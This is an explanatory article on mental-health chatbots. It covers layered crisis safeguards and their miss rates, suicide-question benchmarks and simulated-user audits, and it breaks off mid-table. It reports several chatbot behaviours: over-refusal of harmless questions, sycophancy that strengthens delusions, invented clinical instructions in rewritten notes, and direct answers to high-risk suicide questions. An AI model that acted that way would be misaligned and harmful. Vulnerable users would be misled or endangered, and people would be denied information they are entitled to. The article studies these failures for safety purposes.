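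Patients in several countries can now read their clinical notes online, and models can rewrite the notes in plainer language. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) translated 63 notes from German outpatient clinics into English and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They prompted it to write empathetic, easily readable text using only information from the original notes.

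Psychiatrists counted 134 errors in a sample of 20 notes rewritten by a language model. The most common type was speculation, with 55 errors across 19 of the notes. One original mentioned that the patient's doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this might affect the patient's care. Other errors changed the clinical meaning. The model turned "N3", a code for the size of a medicine package, into an instruction to take an antidepressant three times a day. In another note, it changed "no suicidality" to a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, although the clinical term also covers intentions and behaviour.

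The rewritten notes had 39% more words on average. To expand a few bullet points into warm, complete sentences, a model has to add content the notes don't contain, so a source text protects against errors only if the task keeps the model close to it. The exact error count is uncertain because the psychiatrists did not agree closely on what counted as an error. Newer models would probably make fewer errors. Patients would struggle to catch these mistakes by checking the original, since they were given the new version because the original was hard to understand.

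### Feedback for trainees

Models can also comment on how trainees talk to patients. In a study of role-play training for suicide prevention, reviewed by Leung and colleagues, the model's ratings correlated strongly with those of trained human raters but were more generous. The model therefore ranked the trainees in much the same order as the human raters did, but its higher scores could pass some trainees who should fail. Such feedback is safer for showing trainees what to practise than for deciding whether they are ready to see patients.

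Software can also give feedback during real conversations. Ni and Jia describe HAILEY, which helps volunteers on a peer-support platform write more empathetic messages. The volunteers' replies became substantially more empathetic when they used it. Volunteers work with the software's suggestions, as a therapist would with a draft reply, but this study measured the replies that volunteer and software produced together.

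## Recognising and responding to a crisis

A therapist can correct a model's draft before a patient reads it, but in most chatbot conversations nobody checks the reply. If a user mentions suicide, the software has to detect the danger and respond without human help.

Crises come up often in chatbot conversations because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. Thomas Insel's *Chatbot Safety* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 800 million, so these percentages would represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them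 can change the figures considerably, and that a system sensitive enough to find most of them will also raise false alarms.

Even clinicians cannot reliably predict suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that clinicians consider what a person says together with their history and circumstances, such as isolation or a recent crisis. Past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors, but most chatbots have no record of them. Risk can also rise and fall within one conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, adds that most people who die by suicide had denied any intent when asked.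 It is therefore fairer to judge chatbots on how they respond to signs of risk than on whether they predict who will act.

### A layered safeguard, step by step

A safeguard is a component that detects risk or restrains a model's output. Slingshot AI's chatbot, Ash, has several that back each other up. Stamatis and colleagues described the arrangement in January 2026:

1. The chat model is trained to recognise signs of suicide or self-harm and to include crisis contacts in its reply. In the United States these include 988, a crisis line that people can call or text.
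2. A separate, fast classifier checks the user's messages. It converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might indicate risk. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible, which means accepting many false alarms.
3. A slower LLM examines the flagged messages and rejects the false alarms.
4. If the LLM confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis contacts and direct routes to human support.
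5. The app then monitors the chat model's replies more closely for up to five turns, or until the session ends.

The slower LLM cannot catch a risky message that the fast classifier missed, so their errors add up. If the classifier flags 98% of risky messages and the LLM confirms 95% of those, together they detect 93%. If the chat model independently missed 10% of risky messages, the chat model and the detection system would both fail on only 0.7%. In practice the failure rate would probably be higher, because vague messages are hard for both.

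The two systems also use different information. The classifier has no access to the chat model's replies, so a bad reply cannot suppress the banner. The chat model can use the whole conversation. In one session, a user's later references to self-harm made sense only in light of an earlier explanation. The classifier did not react to them, but the chat model gave crisis contacts. The separation also lets a conversation continue when appropriate. For example, a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner while the chat model stays on the subject they came to discuss.

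General-purpose chatbots also have layers, which Saltz and Leibowicz divide into the model's training, the design of the product around it, and the company's policies on matters such as when to involve a human. OpenAI, for example, moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model.

### What the audit of 20,000 conversations counted

Stamatis and colleagues tested these layers with real users who had agreed to share their data. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers had refined its instructions by comparing its ratings with psychologists'. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

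| Stage | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged a possible risk | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Ash's classifier had also flagged it | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chat model had given crisis contacts | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User received no crisis contacts | 3 | 0 | 3 |

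All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the only sign of self-harm was an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash urged the user to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, Ash helped the user calm down but offered no crisis contacts.

The paper's miss rate of 0.38% is these three sessions divided by the 800 that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. Without those, the miss rate is at least 0.56% (three of 536), and it would be higher if some of the sessions that the classifier flagged involved no real risk. By the same calculation, the classifier alone missed at least 15% of the risky sessions (80 of 536), though the chat model compensated for nearly all of these misses.

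The 0.38% also leaves out any cases among the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag, which no psychologist read. If one in 500 of these involved a risk, there would be about 38 more cases. Failures could be more common among them than among the counted cases, because a message too vague for the judge to flag may also be too vague for Ash to recognise as a risk. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is a lower bound. The December result may also look better because the judge had to flag a conversation in three of its four assessments, whereas one was enough in September. This left fewer borderline cases for the psychologists to review.

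Slingshot ran the audit and employed four of its six authors. The team did not measure false alarms, and they counted the banner as a success whatever the chat model wrote alongside it. The audit's main strength is that the messages came from real users, who often express distress in ways researchers would not think to test.

### Questions that clinicians ranked by risk

In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues put the same 30 questions related to suicide to several chatbots and compared the answers. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly, on a five-level scale. The lowest-risk questions were about statistics or public policy, while direct answers to the highest-risk questions could make a suicide attempt more dangerous.

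ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave no direct answers to very-high-risk questions, HealthDay reports. But they did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels and, after allowing for chance, were about as likely to answer a high-risk question directly as a very-low-risk one. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions directly, while the chatbots sometimes hesitated to answer requests for help.

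McBain's group repeated the test in March 2026 with newer versions of the three chatbots, plus Grok and Llama. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent every question 100 times through each company's public website and 100 times through its API, the connection that other developers use to build products on a model. Stamatis and colleagues had already asked Ash and three versions of GPT-5 the same questions. The table shows the percentage of direct answers.

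| Risk of a direct answer | Five chatbots, public websites | Five chatbots, API | GPT-5.2, API | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 48 | 80 | 56 | 0 |
| Medium | 71 | 87 | 66 | 18 |
| Low | 98 | 100 | 92 | 27 |
| Very low | 99 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The public websites were more cautious than the API, especially with the riskier questions. Through the API, Claude and Grok answered one very-high-risk question every time. On their websites, Claude never answered it and Grok answered it 16% of the time. Companies add hidden instructions and moderation to their own products, which probably explains much of the difference. A small developer who builds a wellness app or a game on the API may get the less cautious behaviour without realising it.

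Newer versions were not always more cautious. In 2025, Gemini was the least likely of the three chatbots tested to answer questions directly, and none of them did so at the highest risk level. In 2026, Gemini's website was the most likely of the five to answer directly, and it did so 83% of the time for one question at the highest risk level. When chatbots directly answered high-risk or very-high-risk questions, they included a referral to crisis services or a professional in 74% of cases on the websites and 64% through the API.

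Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose models tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between a company's own product and its API may persist, because it depends on how the company builds the product as well as on the model.

### The cost of refusing

Ash gave no direct answers to high-risk questions, but it also directly answered only about 5% of very-low-risk ones. This is over-refusal, in which a safeguard withholds harmless or useful information. Its caution did not closely follow the clinicians' risk ranking, since it answered medium-risk questions directly more often than very-low-risk ones. It directly answered only 27% of low-risk questions, which include those from people who want to support a suicidal friend or find help online.

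An indirect answer is not always a refusal. Ash might ask why the user wants to know, which would be sensible in a therapy app but could annoy a student who just needs a statistic. The test recorded only whether the answer was direct, so thoughtful questions and stock refusals were counted the same way. Stamatis and colleagues also tested the chat model without the classifier and banner.

A direct answer can be the safest response to some medium-risk questions, such as requests for advice about suicidal thoughts, because a good answer offers support and crisis contacts. Grok's website directly answered none of 200 such requests, while each of the other four directly answered at least 90% of them. Grok looks more cautious in the overall figures partly because it did not directly answer these requests for help.

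Referring someone to a hotline can also be a way to end the conversation. Ateev Mehrotra, who worked on the 2025 study, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots have mostly responded to suicidal thoughts by putting responsibility back on the person. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation may abandon the user in a crisis and itself cause harm. But a chatbot that keeps talking has more chances to make a mistake, so a developer who wants to reduce over-refusal has to improve the model's judgement as well as loosen its restrictions.

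### Tests with simulated users

The 30 questions are single messages without context, but people may reveal suicidal thoughts only after a long conversation. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a simulated-user audit, a test in which one model plays a vulnerable user and the chatbot's replies are scored. Spring Health, an American company that provides mental health care through employers and health plans, led its development. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current version:

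1. Clinicians helped create 100 fictional users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation and how openly they disclose their thoughts.
2. An LLM plays each user in two separate conversations with the chatbot, with up to 30 turns in each.
3. A second LLM, the judge, answers up to 35 questions about the conversation, most of them yes-or-no.
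4. The answers determine ratings for whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked questions to confirm it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI.

The ratings range from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", with a middle rating for flaws that are unlikely to hurt anyone. The judge can also mark an area as irrelevant to the conversation. Because the judge works through specific questions, developers can see which failure caused a poor rating. In an earlier version, the judge gave only the ratings, and nobody could tell how it had reached them.

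Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared the judge with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They used an earlier version, with 90 conversations between ten fictional users and the chatbots GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure much like Cohen's kappa. The main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81.

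This does not make the judge more reliable than a clinician, because a majority view smooths out individual disagreements. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76. The four LLMs they tried as judges also missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated potentially harmful. Clinicians sometimes disagreed starkly, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

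Across all five areas, 31% of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm". Clinicians found that the chatbot had ignored signs of risk in only 1.5% of their ratings for detection. The most common serious problem was failing to confirm the risk. In 53% of the ratings for that area, the chatbot had not asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was safe. Without asking, a chatbot cannot tell whether someone needs a sympathetic conversation or immediate help. In 15% of the ratings for guiding users to human care, the chatbot had not given a valid 24-hour crisis contact.

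Spring Health employed all the authors and clinicians, and the clinicians may have agreed with each other more than clinicians from different organisations would. The simulated users matched their intended level of openness in only 37% of ratings, so the test may not represent guarded users well. None of the simulated users was under 18. VERA-MH also assesses only the text of the chat, so a banner like Ash's or a transfer to a human does not count towards the score.

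Spring Health has used the test on its own AI, which helps people prepare for a first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that it scored 82 out of 100, up from 76 before the company worked on the weaknesses the test revealed. Mathew also reports that the AI outperformed general-purpose chatbots. Belli and colleagues, by contrast, give 20 figures for each chatbot because a single score loses information. They also warn that developers could tune a product to the published set of fictional users. The higher score may reflect a safer product, a better fit to the test, or both.

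OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, using automated scoring. The October 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. For psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so these results don't show how often the model fails in everyday use.

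Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, but they agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses. If they had used "desirable" and "undesirable" equally often, their kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. A compliance score above 90% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good response, on which clinicians only partly agree.

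The non-profit Transluce, an outside evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with related writing and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. A model might urge the user to seek support and supply harmful material in the same reply, and would then pass a test that only checks for a hotline number.

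Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. They did worse on eating disorders, where people may describe dangerous behaviour as dieting or discipline. Both tests focus on recognisable problems, although harm can also build up over many conversations without an emergency.

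### Whether people use the crisis contacts

Most of these tests count giving a crisis contact as part of a good response, but some apps fail to give one. A review of 11 studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites research in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

Much less evidence exists on whether people use the crisis number they are given. Insel knows of one study, by the online support service Koko, in which about a third of users said they would use it. The researchers did not verify how many called, and Insel suspects the share was far lower. The Ash audit recorded whether users received crisis contacts but not whether they used them.

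Some people do not know that crisis lines exist. Saltz and Leibowicz report that others avoid them because they fear a police visit or being held in hospital against their will. Repeating a crisis line's number does not address these fears, but a chatbot might uncover them by asking what is stopping the person from calling.

Insel wants chatbots to connect people to help directly, for example by putting them through to a crisis service, arranging an appointment or alerting a human when the danger is high. Spring Health says its AI passes users at risk to a licensed clinician at any hour. A company that already provides care can feasibly do this, but it is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

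An app could instead alert a friend or relative, which would require fewer staff. But people who avoid hotlines because they fear losing control might also hide their thoughts from an app that could contact their family. A false alarm would reveal private information for no benefit. Letting users choose the person in advance and telling them what would trigger an alert would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

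Saltz and Leibowicz raise the more modest possibility that chatbots could act like the "gatekeepers" in a common suicide prevention programme. Gatekeepers are members of the public trained to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. The chatbots that Bentley and colleagues tested would often have fallen short in this role, because they gave advice without first asking whether the user was safe.

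## Reinforcing delusions and harmful thinking over a conversation

Most crisis safeguards look for signs of an emergency in individual messages or replies. A chatbot can also do harm through replies that each seem friendly but together strengthen a belief that is part of the user's illness. The clearest example is psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and often have delusions, false beliefs they hold firmly despite evidence against them.

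### How a conversation can strengthen a delusion

Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him, because their lights come on when he gets home. He mentions this to a chatbot, which replies that he is observant and that the pattern sounds unusual, and he feels understood. The next evening he adds that their dog barks whenever he makes a phone call, and the chatbot suggests that the two might be connected. By the end of the week, he takes it for granted that the neighbours are watching him and asks the chatbot why.

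The growing conversation also affects the model, because an LLM generates each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier replies. On the first evening, that text contains one uncertain remark. A week later, it contains pages in which both sides treat the surveillance as real, which makes the model more likely to do so again. If the chatbot expresses doubt, the man can rephrase his question or start a new chat, which he could not do with a sceptical friend.

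In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this process bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. More paranoid messages from either side led to more paranoid replies from the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had prompted some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia from the start.

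### Why models tend to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It can result from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its replies. Dohnány and colleagues point out that raters, like everyone else, prefer information that fits what they already believe.

Suppose raters compare two equally accurate replies, one that agrees with the user and one that gently disagrees, and choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. Over many thousands of comparisons, this mild preference becomes a consistent signal, and the model learns to agree more often. The raters also judge each reply as soon as they read it, so their scores cannot reflect how a user feels a month later. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as a proxy failure, in which training improves something easy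 to measure (approval) instead of what people actually want (well-being).

Training for warmth can have similar side effects. In one study they cite, models trained to give more empathetic replies also became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistaken beliefs. Users also tend to underestimate sycophancy, so the man in the example may take the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation when it is largely repeating his own idea.

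### Agreement in psychosis and reassurance in OCD

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how replies that would help most people can make five kinds of vulnerability worse. The last column of the table gives the relative risk the researchers later found in simulated conversations.

| Vulnerability | Reply that seems supportive | Possible result | Risk |
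|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Agrees that the neighbours are watching | Firmer conviction | High |
| Mania | Praises plans that leave little time for sleep | More activity, less sleep | High |
| Depression | Calls withdrawal from other people understandable | More hopelessness and isolation | Medium |
| Insecure attachment | Offers strong or exclusive affection | Greater reliance on the chatbot | Medium |
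| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | Repeats that there is no contamination | More checking and avoidance | Low |

People with OCD have intrusive, distressing thoughts and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts, which can include asking for reassurance. Suppose a woman fears that a door handle has contaminated her hands. A chatbot correctly tells her that the risk is tiny, and she feels better. An hour later the doubt returns and she asks again. Because asking brings relief, she asks more often and never learns that the doubt would fade by itself.

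Every answer the woman gets about the door handle may be true, but the repetition harms her. In psychosis, the harm comes from what the chatbot agrees with. A fact-checking program might therefore catch the reply about the neighbours but would approve all the replies about the door handle. To help the woman, a chatbot would have to recognise the pattern across the conversation, explain it kindly and stop reassuring her.

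Chatbots should also avoid flatly contradicting someone with psychosis. A reviewer of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the published version of the study, noted in the peer review file that good therapy for psychosis depends on validating emotions and does not mainly challenge beliefs. A chatbot can acknowledge that it is frightening to feel watched without agreeing that anyone is watching.

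The reviewer also noted that people who know nothing about OCD usually offer reassurance too, and asked whether chatbots should do better. The researchers replied that chatbots should, because they are always available, many users see them as authorities, and they can repeat the same harmful pattern with many vulnerable people.

### The SIM-VAIL audit

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested chatbots for these loops with SIM-VAIL, a simulated-user audit published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They created 30 user profiles by combining the five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky action or praise for an extreme state of mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. LLM judges scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including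 sycophancy, reinforcement of beliefs, help with risky actions, and stigma.

The simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a harmful reply. In at least 518 conversations (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave such a reply in only two of its 90 conversations and had the lowest average score, while Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, but Grok was an exception.

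The models also had different weaknesses. GPT-4o did worse with psychosis and mania than with OCD. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when users sought a dependent relationship or glorified their condition. Both versions of Grok did especially badly with mania. According to the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, the nine models date from May 2024 to September 2025. Their developers have since released newer ones.

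Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and also scored individual turns, which could have favoured its own replies. When the researchers had four of the tested models judge the conversations, the models rated their own replies an average of 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.2 points. The main ranking came from Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine tested models. Its scores correlated at 0.9 with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

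Risk tended to build up over a conversation, and it did so fastest in conversations about mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe and others deteriorated gradually. In a third group, the chatbot's replies became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way, and in a fourth they got worse and then recovered.

Another peer reviewer objected that rising scores do not prove a loop, because a chatbot might get worse over time whatever the user writes. The researchers responded with two experiments on 516 of the conversations, starting from the first reply that scored 7 or more. When they replaced the user's previous message with a calmer one, the chatbot's new reply was less concerning. When they instead replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in the original version. The difference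 was still 0.42 points five turns later.

These experiments show that a chatbot's behaviour depends on the user's messages and on its own earlier replies. They cannot show that agreement strengthens a person's belief, because the simulated user was a program instructed to keep pushing. The conversations also lasted only ten turns, while some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

To check the scores, the researchers recruited 27 doctors, who gave about 490 ratings of 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but this is a weak test because the doctors agreed so little with each other. Nine of the 27 were GPs or general doctors, one was an anaesthetist, one was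 listed as "other", and 16 did not disclose a specialty. The doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could not assess how a conversation developed. The study's lead author, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the full conversations, and those scores matched the judge's more closely (0.73).

Weilnhammer and colleagues also report trade-offs between risks, although the risks mostly rose and fell together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 62% of the variation. Conversations about psychosis and mania tended towards open dangers, such as harm to others, while those about depression, OCD and insecure attachment tended towards dependence and endless reassurance. A developer who makes a chatbot warmer so that it does not seem dismissive might therefore encourage dependence. This is only a prediction from patterns in the scores, since the researchers did not test how reducing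 one risk affects the others.

The University of Oxford, where the senior author works, warns that the results do not show how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use, because the audit deliberately puts chatbots under pressure. The researchers accessed the chatbots through the API, so they did not test the safeguards that companies build into their own apps.

### Stigma and unsuitable replies to symptoms

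A model can also respond badly to a single message. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) used ten clinical guidelines and manuals to define good therapy, then tested several models in two experiments.

The first experiment measured stigma with questions from a long-running American survey. The models read short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then answered questions such as whether they would work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. No model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles, but every model always gave a stigmatising answer when asked about the person with alcohol dependence marrying into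 the family. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a user with one of these conditions.

In the second experiment, the models responded to ten messages that a psychiatrist had written to express delusions, hallucinations, mania, suicidal thoughts or OCD. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with a prompt that summarised the clinical guidelines. They responded well to mania, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. One message expressed the delusion of being dead. Every model replied with a request to say more, and none replied that the writer was alive.

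Five publicly available chatbots for therapy or support, including 7 Cups' Noni and a "Therapist" character on Character.AI, gave appropriate replies only about half the time. This figure is rough because it is based on ten messages per chatbot.

The models did well with mania in Moore and colleagues' study, but mania was among the riskiest conditions in SIM-VAIL. Moore and colleagues scored one reply to each message, whereas SIM-VAIL's simulated users kept pressing for up to ten turns. The two studies also used mostly different models. A chatbot that recognises mania in a single message may still come to encourage it over a longer conversation.

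GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and there have been signs of progress since. For example, most newer models had safer results in SIM-VAIL, and OpenAI measured an improvement in its own 2025 tests on psychosis and mania. Neither evaluation used Moore and colleagues' ten messages, so the results are not directly comparable with theirs.

### Reported cases and lawsuits

According to Morrin and colleagues, clinicians and public reports increasingly describe a minority of users who drift towards highly questionable convictions over days or weeks of conversation. The press often calls this "AI psychosis". Psychiatrists Matthew Nour and Alastair Reid, writing with Dohnány and colleagues, report similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics, but give no numbers or case details. Nour is also the senior author of the SIM-VAIL study and works for Microsoft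 AI.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 such cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide and 13 a psychiatric hospital stay, in one case followed by suicide. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI in ten, all of which concerned minors. Most of these figures count articles rather than cases, so a widely covered death is counted several times, and the figures do not show what proportion of the cases were fatal.

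The evidence in these articles is thin. Thirty-four relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on a police or medical document. More than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four mentioned any other possible explanation for what happened. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but they leave out other parts of the person's life, such as drug use, lack of sleep or a recent loss.

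Lawsuits affect which cases become known. Of the 45 articles for which Hudon recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Some families allege that negligent design, including poor content filters and a failure to intervene in a crisis, contributed to a relative's death. In August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, by Diel, Torous and colleagues, reported that no court had ruled on whether the claims in such filings were true.

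Hudon also recorded the companies' responses in 60 of the articles. They announced safety updates in 27, declined to comment in 17, changed a policy in nine and disputed the claims in four. The changes included content warnings, age restrictions and emergency help messages. A safety update does not establish that the earlier version caused a death, since a company may update its product as a precaution or because of public pressure.

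### What is known about frequency

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the possible harms of LLM chatbots and found 22 kinds of harm. These kinds come from 32 papers of theory and commentary, so they are concerns that people have raised. Twelve of these papers mention false information, nine mention sycophancy, and only one mentions the sudden loss of support if a service shuts down, but these counts don't measure how often each harm occurs.

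Only seven of the 119 papers focused on psychosis. Another 29 studied chatbots used for mental health support, and 18 of those tested replies to invented cases or set questions. Such tests show that a model can give a harmful reply, but not how many users receive one or how it affects them. One survey in the review suggests that regular users rarely encounter harmful content. Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unknown how often most harms occur, and that researchers have not studied whether bad replies damage users' mental health.

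OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania does not fill this gap, because it includes people who were already ill. Some users will also become ill by coincidence. If one person in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year, there would be 140,000 new cases a year among 700 million users even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have chat histories containing long conversations about their delusions.

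### Whether chatbots cause the illness

A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might worsen or speed up an illness that had already begun. Or it might have no effect, and people who are becoming ill might use chatbots more. Different explanations could be true of different people.

The argument that chatbots cause psychosis relies mainly on reports of people with no known history of mental illness. But everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, and the early signs are easy to miss. Press reports that leave out a person's history cannot rule out that these signs were already there.

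There are better reasons to suspect that chatbots can worsen an illness. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, as Dohnány and colleagues note, so a few agreeable replies may affect them more than they would affect other people. SIM-VAIL shows that chatbots can give such replies, particularly as a conversation goes on. Studies have yet to measure how real patients' beliefs change after they read them.

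Some evidence also suggests that illness leads people to chatbots. People with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely, and loneliness is associated with heavier chatbot use. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The study did not examine psychosis, where the direction could differ.

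Records from before, during and after an illness could help researchers distinguish between the three explanations. Comparing users before and after a change that made a chatbot less agreeable could also help.

| Explanation | Expected order of events | Expected effect of a less agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause illness | Heavy use, then the first symptoms | Fewer new cases |
| Chatbots worsen illness | Early symptoms, then heavy use, then a faster decline than in similar patients who do not use chatbots | Similar number of new cases, but less severe |
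| Illness leads people to chatbots | Early symptoms, then heavy use, with the same decline as in similar patients who do not use chatbots | No change in illness |

Even if someone's chatbot use increased before anyone noticed symptoms, it may not have caused them, because sleeplessness or growing suspicion may lead a person to use a chatbot more weeks before others notice the illness. Researchers would need dated conversations as well as medical records to see whether the user or the chatbot first raised a delusional idea, and whether the user became more certain after the chatbot agreed. They would also need comparable people who did not use chatbots, and a count of all users, which press reports cannot provide.

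A randomised trial would give the clearest answer about whether chatbots worsen psychosis. Researchers could offer some existing users a safer version and leave others with the standard one, since it would be unethical to give people at risk of psychosis a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. If the group offered the safer version had fewer relapses or held their delusions less firmly, the standard chatbot was probably contributing to the illness. Such a trial would need close clinical supervision and many participants, because serious episodes are rare. A study linking conversations to diagnoses would also need users' consent and cooperation from the AI companies and health services that hold the data.

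## Over-reliance by patients and clinicians

Over-reliance means trusting or depending on automated advice more than its quality warrants. People may believe bad advice, as when a man stops taking his antidepressant because a chatbot wrongly tells him he can. They may also use a chatbot in place of care, as when a woman discusses her panic attacks with one every night and cancels her first appointment with a therapist. Others become emotionally dependent, like a student who is distressed whenever the service is down and would rather talk to it than to his friends.

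Bad advice is easy to believe because a model writes true and false sentences in the same fluent, confident style, so the man can't tell from the wording that the advice is wrong. The woman's chatbot answers at three in the morning, while a therapist may have a waiting list of months. The student's chatbot is always warm, he never has to do anything for it in return, and its sycophancy makes it even more pleasant to talk to. Better answers would have protected the man, but they might give the woman and the student more reason to keep chatting.

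### How many people use chatbots for support

In November 2026, Gallup published an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

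Other surveys give very different figures. O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026) reports Pew Research Center results. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also surveyed Americans. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) covers young people in Britain, and Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) describes an Ipsos BVA poll. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of British adults before a trial, as reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

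| Survey | People | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Companionship | 33% |
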